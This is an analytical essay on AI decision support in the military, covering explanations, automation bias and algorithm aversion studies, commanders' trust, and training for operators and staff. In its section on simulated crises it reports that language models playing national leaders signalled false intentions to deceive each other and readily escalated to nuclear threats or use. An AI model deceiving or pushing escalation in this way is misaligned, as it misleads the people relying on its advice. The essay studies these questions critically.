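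Explanations can do more than this when they direct people to evidence they can judge for themselves. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an earlier study in which people tried to spot deceptive writing with an AI's help. All three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. The paper also estimates that most of the possible benefit comes from helping people use information already in the text, which is close to what the heatmap did for the submarine officer. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which measures of uncertainty improved decisions compared with a prediction alone. For operators, this evidence favours showing the AI's uncertainty and pointing to something they can check over arguing for the AI's answer. None of these experiments tested soldiers on military tasks, and automation bias needs separate evidence.

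### What each person needs from the same sighting

The officer at the periscope needs very little text, just enough to know that the classifier is unsure, which part of the boat to look at, and how soon the boat will arrive at its present course and speed. A warning that the classifier has no class for fishing boats would help more than the heatmap, because the officer would then know not to choose between the two leading labels. But the officer needs to learn this before the patrol, since there may be no time to read it during one.

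In the scenario the same officer reads the screen and orders the dive. A captain deciding on the officer's report would need to hear what the officer saw, how sure they are and what could still prove them wrong. "The system says military, 20 per cent" would be a poor report because it leaves out the harpoon and the higher score for another class. The captain also has to know which pieces of evidence are independent. Sonar confirmed that there were three vessels, but it did not show whether the third was a warship. JSP 936 recommends that, for high-risk products made with AI, the person who owns the risk of the decision have access to information on how the AI was developed, used and assured. A captain could use that information in port to decide when the crew may rely on the classifier.

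A legal adviser would want the facts for and against the boat being a lawful target, including its behaviour, the time of the image and any remaining doubt. The heatmap is weak evidence on this point, because a bright patch over the bow explains the classifier's score but doesn't show whether the object there is a weapon. A submarine may have no lawyer aboard, so much of the advice has to come earlier, when staff ashore write the rules of engagement. At that stage the adviser needs a global explanation of the classifier. If it shows that the classifier cannot recognise fishing boats, the rules could forbid attacks that rely on its label unless a person has also identified the boat visually.

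Testers can use far more detail than anyone on the submarine. They need the list of classes, the origin of the training pictures, and error rates for each type of vessel in different light and weather. They can also use heatmaps to look for general faults. If heatmaps from hundreds of pictures show that any long object on the bow raises the military score, testers can edit harpoons, cranes and masts into and out of the images and measure the effect. Developers can then add pictures of whalers to the training data or give the model a way to report an unknown vessel. Crews should receive some of the testers' findings as a short statement of known weaknesses, perhaps on a model card, which is a standard summary of what a model is for and how it performed.

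Suppose the officer had mistaken the boat for a warship and the submarine had sunk it. To reconstruct what the crew knew, an investigator would need the original image, the model version, the scores, the heatmaps as displayed, the sonar record, and the time of every click and order. Rerunning the explanation software later might produce different heatmaps, because RISE uses random patches. Martens and colleagues also warn that some methods produce different explanations from the same data and model. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB include logging in their design so that others can review the case later. The log would show that the officer opened the heatmap but not whether the officer understood it, so the investigator would still have to ask what the officer concluded and why.

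### Reasons or familiarity?

Whether soldiers need explanations at all is disputed. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Wood (2024) argues that explanations mainly serve the engineers who design AI systems and trace their faults, while people who use the systems in combat need to predict what the systems will do. Someone who knows when a weapon will fail can use it responsibly without knowing why it fails, and a full explanation may be too long to read in the time available. A short one leaves out many of the factors behind an output and may omit the one that matters. Wood uses Rudin's husky example to show that a faulty explanation can be convincing.

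Wood proposes instead that soldiers treat an opaque system somewhat as a handler treats a military dog. Handlers cannot read a dog's mind, but after long training together they know when it will behave and when it may not. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own Labrador, and he doubts that a written guide to them would help a stranger. An animal psychologist may understand dogs better in general but predict this one less well than its owner does. Wood also worries that explanations will make armed forces complacent, either by leading them to think that anyone can operate any system after a general course or by becoming a formality before deployment. His examples include weapons that select their own targets, but much of his argument applies equally to software that advises a person.

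He supports it with the case of Iran Air Flight 655. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis air defence system, mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Wood attributes this to failures of teamwork between people and machines, and argues that a more explainable Aegis would not have prevented it. He is probably right that explaining the algorithms would not have helped, but the crew did need a clear view of the evidence about that particular aircraft. Crew members reported the airliner descending while the ship's data showed it climbing, a discrepancy that investigators could establish only because the system had kept a record.

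Other institutions give explanation more weight. Wood himself notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Pentagon both list explainability as a requirement for responsible military AI. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB argue that users must be able to understand a result, and how the system derived it, to override it and take responsibility for the decision. There is also a legal argument for explanation. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives, and must presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. These duties apply to each attack, so a commander could not show that a particular target was verified by saying that the software is usually right.

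This is a good reply to anyone who would rely on familiarity alone, but it establishes less than supporters of explainable AI sometimes want. The law requires reasons to believe something about the target, which can come from a second sensor, a dated image or an analyst's identification. Explaining the model's internal calculations is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A heatmap does not verify the AI's label when that label is the only evidence, and a commander who has good independent evidence may be able to justify the decision without any explanation of the label.

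Wood's view fits operators best, especially those who work with one stable system and soon find out whether it was right. A sonar operator who tracks ships every day can learn how a classifier tends to behave. The view is a much poorer fit for staff officers who compare AI-generated plans, because they seldom learn how the rejected plan would have turned out. Familiarity also takes time, and military postings are short. Unlike a dog, a model can change its behaviour overnight after a software update. With more than 100,000 people using Maven, it is also hard to see how each of them could become a handler in Wood's demanding sense.

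Commanders and political leaders who never use the system cannot acquire this familiarity. They depend on someone else's judgement, so they need it explained in words, with the evidence and the remaining doubt. Legal advisers are in much the same position. Both sides want the engineers who test the system to have the fullest explanations available. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, still maintains that trust does not require transparency, but he acknowledges that black boxes are a particular problem for assessing military operations after the fact. A handler may have an excellent feel for a system, but that gives an investigator no record to examine.

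## Do operators and commanders trust the output when they should?

Wood's experienced handler knows when to rely on a system and when to doubt it. This is calibrated trust, or reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the current conditions. People can over-rely on a system by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting it when it is right. Over-reliance often comes from automation bias. One common cause of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software even when the evidence favours it.

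Too much trust in automated output and too little may both have led to deaths. In 2003, Patriot air defence batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these partly to failures in automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of too little trust. In its account, Aegis identified the airliner correctly and the crew rejected the system's output.

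### How to measure reliance

To measure either error, a researcher has to know what the person would have decided alone, what the system advised, and what was true. In experiments, researchers usually ask participants for an answer, show them the advice and then ask again. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people follow, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that they reject. Researchers need both figures because a person could score zero on over-reliance by rejecting all advice, or zero on under-reliance by accepting all of it, without exercising any judgement.

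Following wrong advice is an error of commission. People also make errors of omission, when they fail to act because the system gave no alert. An analyst who looks only at frames with a yellow box will miss every launcher the detector misses. Omissions are harder to study, and most of the experiments below do not measure them.

Whether an analyst should defer to the system when they disagree depends on how accurate each is in the current conditions. Suppose there are two possible labels, the analyst alone is right with probability h, the system is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the system is a(1 − h) divided by a(1 − h) + h(1 − a). If the system is right 90 per cent of the time and the analyst 60 per cent, the system is right in about 86 per cent of their disagreements, so the analyst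 should usually defer to it. If bad weather cuts the system's accuracy to 50 per cent, it is right in only 40 per cent of them, and the analyst should usually keep their own label.

### Nine thousand people and a set of aircraft

In the experiment that is the usual starting point for this subject, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and some of the aircraft's features were hidden. In most test rounds, they then received a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described this source as either extensively tested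 and trained or still in testing and training.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds that offered a suggestion. When the suggestion came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. It rose to a peak of 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every practice round right.

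The curve shows how often people switched, not how often they were wrong to, although it is often cited as evidence about automation bias. Whether each suggestion was correct was set at random, so a switch could correct a mistake as well as cause one. The average participant identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing, and so had good reason to listen to an aid described as well tested. Only 25 of 9,016 people answered both of the questions about AI correctly, so there is little data at the top of the scale. The experiment gives good evidence that background affects reliance, but weaker evidence that people with a little knowledge make the most mistakes.

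### Cadets and trainee officers

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3) for the comparison group. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. The lower figures in the paper, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, also count rounds with correct advice.

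The paper's result on under-reliance is less convincing. It reports algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public, and concludes that both groups reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But it counts people as following advice only if they change their answer to match it. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include rounds in which the person already agreed with the AI. If so, a cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would count as averse. About half the advice was correct, so cadets would have to have rejected nearly nine in ten correct suggestions, which is hard to believe given that they identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft. Kahn and colleagues say that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI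 from confidence in a first answer.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often for an aid described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and the cadets did respond reasonably to what they had been told. However, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. An officer who defers to any system with a reassuring test record would behave the same way, and would be safe only if the record were accurate and applied to the conditions at hand.

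It is also unclear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, which may have helped, but they differed from the public sample in other ways too. They all attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. They answered three years later and did much better on the practice task, where the public scored 52 per cent. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores but not for country or year. The cadets were volunteers who received a little course credit, and most had not yet led soldiers.

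Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, studied decisions closer to the use of force. In 2024 they asked 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to protect colleagues with a remote-controlled gun. Each watched 12 clips, about twenty seconds long, of a stranger carrying either a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera or phone. The rules allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had no labels, some had correct labels of the kind an AI detector produces, and some had incorrect ones.

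The labels had no statistically significant effect, whether right or wrong. Correct labels had plenty of room to help, because in one set of clips participants were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people trusted their own eyes, and note that they had warned participants that the labels could be wrong. The sample was small, and some estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. Still, the result is evidence against the common assumption that a label on the screen must influence the person looking at it.

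### Serving personnel

A much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, found that military personnel were wary of AI advice. It used a close replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer and one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision support system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

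This is the most relevant experiment on targeting, because it combines serving personnel, a realistic screen and a decision about force. It shows a preference for human sources, but whether that preference is an error depends on which source is more accurate. An officer who is more cautious about software when many civilians are at risk may be right to be. The comparison would also miss a habit of approving every strike, since someone who did that would treat both sources the same and show no automation bias. For the same reason, it's unclear whether closing the gap between the two sources improved decisions or only produced more approvals.

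A survey also doesn't reproduce the conditions of a targeting cell, such as a daily demand for targets or weeks of night shifts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes reviews reported to last under a minute to automation bias, pressure to produce targets and tired analysts. Shereshevsky himself calls the experiment a single study with clear limitations.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of more senior officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military draws its generals and admirals from this group. Each officer read scenarios in which US Army forces had adopted a new AI technology in a large war, then rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1. The scenarios varied at random in nine ways, including the AI's precision, its autonomy,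 the number of civilians killed and who regulated the AI. This design, called a conjoint experiment, makes it possible to estimate how much each feature contributed to the officers' answers.

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on trust. Compared with a scenario of no more than two deaths, the highest level lowered trust by 0.31, or about one and a quarter points on the original scale. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by about 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with a mix of human and machine control. Whether adversaries or allies used the same technology made no clear difference. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Taken literally, this is the opposite of calibrated trust, because no evidence of performance could change it.

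Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers were never asked to take advice on one. They read about a technology in use in a war, with platforms on the ground, in the air or in space. Lushenko argues that senior officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war, and suggests that anyone who disagrees should repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. The officers also read how many people had died and how much the AI had contributed to the mission, which a commander doesn't know when deciding whether to accept a recommendation, strategic or not. The survey therefore measures which systems officers say they would trust, and it cannot show whether they would notice a bad recommendation from one.

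These studies are evidence against the idea that military personnel automatically defer to AI. The cadets followed some wrong advice, the Australian trainees apparently ignored the labels, and the Israeli personnel preferred human sources. But in the aircraft and video tasks people could check the advice by looking, and none of the tasks lasted long enough for people to become complacent about a reliable system. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a detector is right for six months, operators could therefore stop checking it and still follow it when the weather or the enemy changes.

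### Ten thousand vehicles and two identical lists

In all these experiments, the person who decides sees the advice directly. A commander, however, often receives a list that someone else has already checked. The following example, with invented figures, shows how much can depend on a check the commander never sees.

Suppose a detector examines 500 military vehicles and 9,500 civilian ones. It correctly flags 90 per cent of the military vehicles (450) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilian ones (475). Fewer than half of its flags are right, even though it classifies about 95 per cent of all the vehicles correctly. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because most of the vehicles are civilian, so a detector that never flagged anything would also be right 95 per cent of the time.

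An analyst now reviews the 925 flags. A careful analyst keeps 90 per cent of the correct ones and rejects 80 per cent of the false ones. An analyst who defers to the detector also keeps 90 per cent of the correct flags but rejects only 20 per cent of the false ones.

| Invented figures | Detector alone | After a careful analyst | After an analyst who defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles on the list | 450 | 405 | 405 |
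| Other vehicles on the list | 475 | 95 | 380 |
| Length of the list | 925 | 500 | 785 |
| Share of the list that is right | 49% | 81% | 52% |
| Share of flags the analyst rejected | None | 46% | 15% |

Both lists reach the commander marked "confirmed". The second includes 285 more civilian vehicles, and its success rate is only about three percentage points higher than the detector's own, so its "confirmed" label means very little. It may look like the better work because it contains more targets. A commander who has learned from good analysts to trust confirmed lists will rely on this one just as much, and the list contains nothing to suggest otherwise.

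The same detector and the same careful analyst can also produce a bad list in an area where a smaller share of the vehicles is military. If only 100 of the 10,000 vehicles were military, the detector would produce 90 correct flags and 495 false ones. After the analyst's review, 81 correct and 99 false flags would remain, so only 45 per cent of the list would be right. The military share is likely to fall when a force withdraws or hides and leaves ordinary traffic behind.

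Two pieces of information would help the commander more than an explanation of the detector. One is the share of flags that the analyst rejected. If tests in similar conditions found that half the detector's flags were false, a rejection rate of 15 per cent should prompt questions, though it doesn't prove carelessness. The other is the result of a check of a random sample by someone who hasn't seen the detector's labels. In a sample of 50 vehicles, they should find about ten errors on the careful analyst's list and about 24 on the other. This takes much less time than checking the whole list again.

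*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) argues that armed forces should consider how well people and machine work together, as well as how reliable the model is. The vehicle example supports this, because the detector performs identically in both cases and testing it alone could not show which list the commander will get.

An investigation published in the NZ Herald found that intelligence reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how the intelligence was derived. Without that information, a leader can judge only the people and procedures that produced the report, and only if the report describes them.

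### Rankings, deadlines and summaries

Software often gives senior decision-makers a choice between plans rather than a list of vehicles. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it gives two plans marks out of ten for speed and civilian safety. Plan A gets 8 for speed and 5 for safety, while Plan B gets 5 and 9. If speed has 60 per cent of the weight, Plan A wins by 6.8 to 6.6. With equal weights, Plan B wins by 7.0 to 6.5. The ranking depends on a judgement about how much civilian safety is worth. That judgement is properly the commander's, but a developer or staff officer may have made it months earlier by choosing a default setting.

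A ranking can also hide how uncertain the scores are. A gap of 0.2 means little if each score could easily be wrong by a whole point, but one plan still appears first. The list also directs attention to the plans on it, so if waiting, negotiating or doing nothing is missing, the commander has to think of it unaided. Wood and colleagues note longstanding concerns that decision support systems can weaken judgement through framing (the effect of how a choice is presented) and encourage action bias (a preference for doing something over doing nothing). An unordered set of options, with the main assumption behind each, would reduce the misleading effect of ranking, though it would take longer to read.

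Even small changes in presentation can affect whether people accept AI recommendations. A controlled study from the National Intelligence University (2023) found that people who did not consider themselves experts were significantly more likely to accept an AI agent's recommendations when these looked different each time. Those who considered themselves experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. The recommendations were for user interface settings, which are very different from war plans. A general might well be an expert on the plan and a novice with the software, so it's hard to predict which pattern would apply.

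Time pressure probably increases reliance, but the evidence is indirect. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave people less time, but they also hid more features and always came after the easier ones, so the increase cannot be attributed to time alone. A deadline affects commanders more by limiting the questions they ask than by shortening their look at a picture. A commander with an hour might ask how old the image is, who disagreed and how many flags the analyst rejected, but with two minutes it is easiest just to check that the list says "confirmed" and that a lawyer has seen it.

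AI-written summaries can also remove those questions. An analyst may write that a vehicle is probably a launcher, that the image is three days old and that a colleague suspects a lorry. A summary of forty such reports has to leave most of this out, and may be reduced to "40 launchers identified". If the same detections also feed a map and a ranked target list, the commander sees the claim three times and may think it comes from three sources. A safer template would require every summary to give the age of its oldest important evidence, the number of independent sources and the strongest disagreement. Staff would still have to check that the model had filled it in correctly.

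This account of rankings and summaries is based mostly on reasoning about how such products work. The closest experimental evidence comes from Marusich and colleagues, who found that written justifications made people follow an AI more often, whether or not it was right.

### Language models in simulated crises

A language model could also advise on the largest decisions, including whether to escalate a war. The best-known recent evidence is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three models play the opposing leaders of fictional nuclear powers in a series of crises. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which their developers have since replaced. The models signalled false intentions to deceive each other, and reasoned about what the other side believed and would do next.

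The models also escalated readily. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), his own summary, Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, were used in almost all the games. In three quarters, the rivals threatened to use strategic ones, the much larger weapons aimed at an enemy's homeland. The university's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), instead reports that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. Anyone citing the study should make clear whether they mean threats or actual use.

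The models in these games played leaders and did not advise humans. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. The games would predict a model's effect as an adviser only if the model also favoured escalation when giving advice, and if that advice passed staff review and changed the leader's mind. A leader with real cities to lose may dismiss a proposal that a model treated as a move in a game. But tired staff may leave out the model's recommendation and still pass on its description of the enemy's intentions, which could influence the decision just as much.

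If several departments consult the same model, they may all receive the same mistaken view of the enemy, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Advice from a roomful of officials largely avoids this risk. But models could also improve a discussion. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that their main effect will be to help people think differently about escalation, risk and bargaining. For example, a staff could ask a model to play the adversary and identify where a plan that looks cautious to their own government would seem threatening to the other side. For this use, the model has to suggest possibilities worth examining, which is a lower standard than being right about what to do.

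In the most useful experiment, teams of experienced officers and officials would face the same crisis, some with a model's advice and some without. Researchers would vary whether the advice leaned towards escalation. Comparing the teams' decisions would show how much the model influenced them, which games between models cannot show.

### Does AI erode command judgement?

Some writers expect AI to make human judgement more important in war. *Prediction and Judgment*, in the journal *International Security*, argues that machine learning makes statistical prediction easier, which makes the good data and clear judgement it depends on more valuable. Software might estimate the chance that a vehicle is a launcher, but a person has to decide whether destroying it is worth the risk to a family in a nearby farmhouse. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* adds that machines can replace human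 decision-makers where problems are well defined and data is plentiful, which is rarely the case in war. It concludes that people will be needed more to decide which data to collect, which predictions to make and what to do about them.

Balis and O'Neill (2022) make a practical version of this case in *Trust in AI*. They complain that too many people still do military tasks that technology can do better and faster. They think future commanders must understand AI systems well enough to work with them and challenge them, which will take changes to headquarters, careers and training as well as better software. Their paper builds on an earlier report by QinetiQ, a defence company, so they have some interest in adoption. Even so, they treat a commander's ability to object as a condition of using AI well.

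Other writers fear that judgement will shift from the commander to the software. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing sensing, targeting and "elements of judgment deeper into the system". An article in War on the Rocks imagines a more distant problem, in which commanders carry out an advanced AI's strategies, which may be brilliant but which they cannot understand. Another worry is what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. Dobos and colleagues compare ethical judgement to a muscle that wastes away without use. An officer who has spent ten years approving well-prepared recommendations may have little practice at making hard decisions when the system is down or has no answer.

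This last claim is plausible, but none of the experiments above followed officers long enough to see whether their judgement declined. The experiments also didn't show that officers freed from routine work make better decisions, so the optimists have no direct evidence either.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions, so both could be right. *Prediction and Judgment* concerns how much judgement war will require, while the critics worry about how much of it commanders will exercise. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armed forces have often held back because they could not strike everything. When capacity no longer limits them, any restraint has to come from someone's decision. More targets therefore call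 for more judgement, but commanders have no more time to exercise it. A commander with four hours a day for such decisions would have less than five minutes for each of the 50 targets, whereas at the older rate a new target would arrive every three or four days.

Whether AI frees a commander depends heavily on what the headquarters does with the time AI saves. The commander can spend longer on doubtful decisions if the number of decisions stays steady, but will have less time for each one if the headquarters uses the saved time to produce more targets. In a major war, the headquarters seems more likely to produce more targets unless someone sets a limit, because superiors can easily count targets but can hardly measure good judgement.

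Staff size also matters. According to Kahn and colleagues, US units of twenty people using Maven have matched the performance of a targeting cell from the invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000. Most of those 2,000 were not exercising command judgement, and many did work that can be dropped without harm. But some knew the district or the informant and could tell a commander that a target looked wrong. A commander with twenty staff has fewer people who might object, and so has to do more of the questioning alone.

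## How should training differ from role to role?

The smaller a commander's staff, the more it matters whether training can teach people what to question. In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence assumes that it can. The ministry wants both the people who operate an AI system and those who make decisions about using it to learn how it behaves, how well it performs and where its limits lie, as well as how to operate the software, so that they can adjust their trust to the conditions. It considers it "essential" that training cover a wide variety of scenarios, including unusual cases that strain the team and force it back to "reversionary ways of working", meaning older or manual methods.

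The passages on understanding and trust are advice, but organisations must train and supervise all staff until they are competent, and bring in outside support where their own competence falls short. What counts as competent is less clear. In November 2024 the ministry had no set competency profiles for any AI-specific role. It noted that most of these roles already existed and might need reassessing.

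Public documents since then only partly fill this gap. The Defence AI Centre's most basic category of learner includes every employee, so it is too broad to define what a targeting lawyer should be able to do. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises statements from the senior officers responsible for AI in each part of the ministry. Seventeen organisations, ranging from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, had appointed such an officer. More than half of the organisations, which probably means at least nine, had introduced AI ethics guidance and training. That figure does not show how many people took a course, or whether any of them practised on a system. The biggest problem across all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. Most also stressed continued AI training for senior leaders, and some organisations lacked the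 expertise to be what the ministry calls "intelligent customers" of their suppliers.

### Six hours with Maven

*Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (Stenson, 2026) reports that staff at the US Army's Fort Leavenworth in Kansas trained instructors from 23 to 27 February 2026. They then planned a standard eight-hour, hands-on course for operators. The Army's staff college also planned to add Maven to its core course for mid-ranking officers, so that graduates would know the system their units use.

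By June the operator course had shrunk to six hours, according to the Mission Command Center of Excellence's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026). Senior leaders could take a two-hour overview, and "builders", who make dashboards and applications inside Maven, had a 40-hour course. When instructors taught twelve soldiers in Puerto Rico that month, the operator course focused on making maps and adding data layers to them.

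The staff college gives some officers much more time. *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (Hauck, 2026) describes a 48-hour elective that 130 students took this year. Nearly two thirds of them had little or no experience of using AI in operations. They learned how language models work and then built AI agents, programs that carry out tasks, for their next units. One instructor compares AI to a rifle, whose workings every soldier has to know. This is a good argument for teaching how AI works, but an officer may never notice a bad summary, unlike a jammed rifle, which is obvious at once.

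The Marine Corps relies more on self-study for now. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Corps offers Maven training materials on a secure website, with a fuller implementation plan to follow. About 5,500 marines used the system in a single month that summer.

Six or eight hours is enough to teach someone to log in, find the right map, check how old the data is and handle classified exports. USAREUR-AF's *Course Syllabus* (2026), an unofficial draft of uncertain origin, suggests that such topics quickly fill a day. It gives AI 45 of its 480 minutes, split between submitting a query and understanding the limits of the output. This is not the Fort Leavenworth course, but the balance seems believable for a first day on a large platform.

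A short course is much less able to show whether someone can catch the system's mistakes. Suppose a test includes five wrongly labelled images and the pass mark is four. An operator who catches only 60 per cent of errors would still pass about a third of the time. With 20 wrong labels and a pass mark of 16, the same operator would pass about 5 per cent of the time, and one who catches 90 per cent of errors would pass about 96 per cent of the time. If one label in ten is wrong, the longer test needs 200 images and takes 100 minutes at half a minute per image. Testing for just one type of error would therefore take up more than a quarter of the six-hour course.

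### Does training reduce over-reliance?

There is evidence that training can help people catch an automated aid's failures, but only the kind of failure they have practised. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail, but only half experienced failures during training, when the aid twice failed to raise an alarm. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80 per cent of the students who had only been warned failed to catch it in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced misses. At the next miss the figures were 22 and 18 per cent, presumably because the students who had only been warned had learned from the first one.

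The practice did not help with false advice. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74 per cent of the students followed it, and the two groups did about equally badly. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the readings they needed to prove it wrong. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, practice with false diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't make them watch for missed alarms. The 2008 results come from only 23 people, so the percentages are rough, but together the experiments suggest that trainees need to practise handling each type of failure separately.

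The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is compatible with the spacecraft experiment if "prevented" means "eliminated", because even the students who had experienced missed alarms sometimes overlooked new ones.

The evidence for general AI courses is weaker. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically and was more than three times as long as the Maven operator course. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o recommendations that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored 14 percentage points lower than doctors whose recommendations had no added errors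 (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. Part of the gap could also come from lacking good advice in those three cases rather than following bad advice.

Changes to the screen can add to what training achieves. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training judged similar cases, half of which came with flawed advice. Some also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation that the researchers had computed from three different AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (1.4 to 13.9). An armed force could copy this design, but it would help less if the rating models made the same mistakes as the model they were rating.

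Kahn and colleagues interpret their West Point results as initial evidence that training and familiarity make the use of AI safer, but their comparison could not isolate the effect of training, so it is still unclear whether training itself makes soldiers' use of AI safer. The Army could find out fairly cheaply. Instructors cannot teach every unit at once, so they could choose at random which units take the course first, then give all the units the same test before the rest start.

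### A syllabus for five roles

These findings suggest that practice with specific mistakes works better than general warnings. The syllabus below applies this to the main roles, but it is a proposal and has not been tested.

Operators need to avoid accepting a confident label that is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that offers a model for a training exercise. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers were correct 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

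A version for analysts could use 200 images from the launcher detector. The first 30 labels would be correct, and 20 of the other 170 would be wrong despite confidence scores above 0.95. Trainers should choose mistakes the detector really makes, such as labelling timber lorries as launchers at dusk, because invented ones would teach analysts to look for the wrong things. Some frames should also contain a launcher but no box, since practice with false labels may not prepare analysts for missed launchers. Instructors would then go through every error with the trainees. The training has worked if, on new images several weeks later, analysts follow fewer wrong labels and overlook fewer unboxed launchers than before, without rejecting more correct labels. The last condition matters because one wrong label in nine may be far more than analysts meet in service, and they could leave the course distrusting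 correct labels too.

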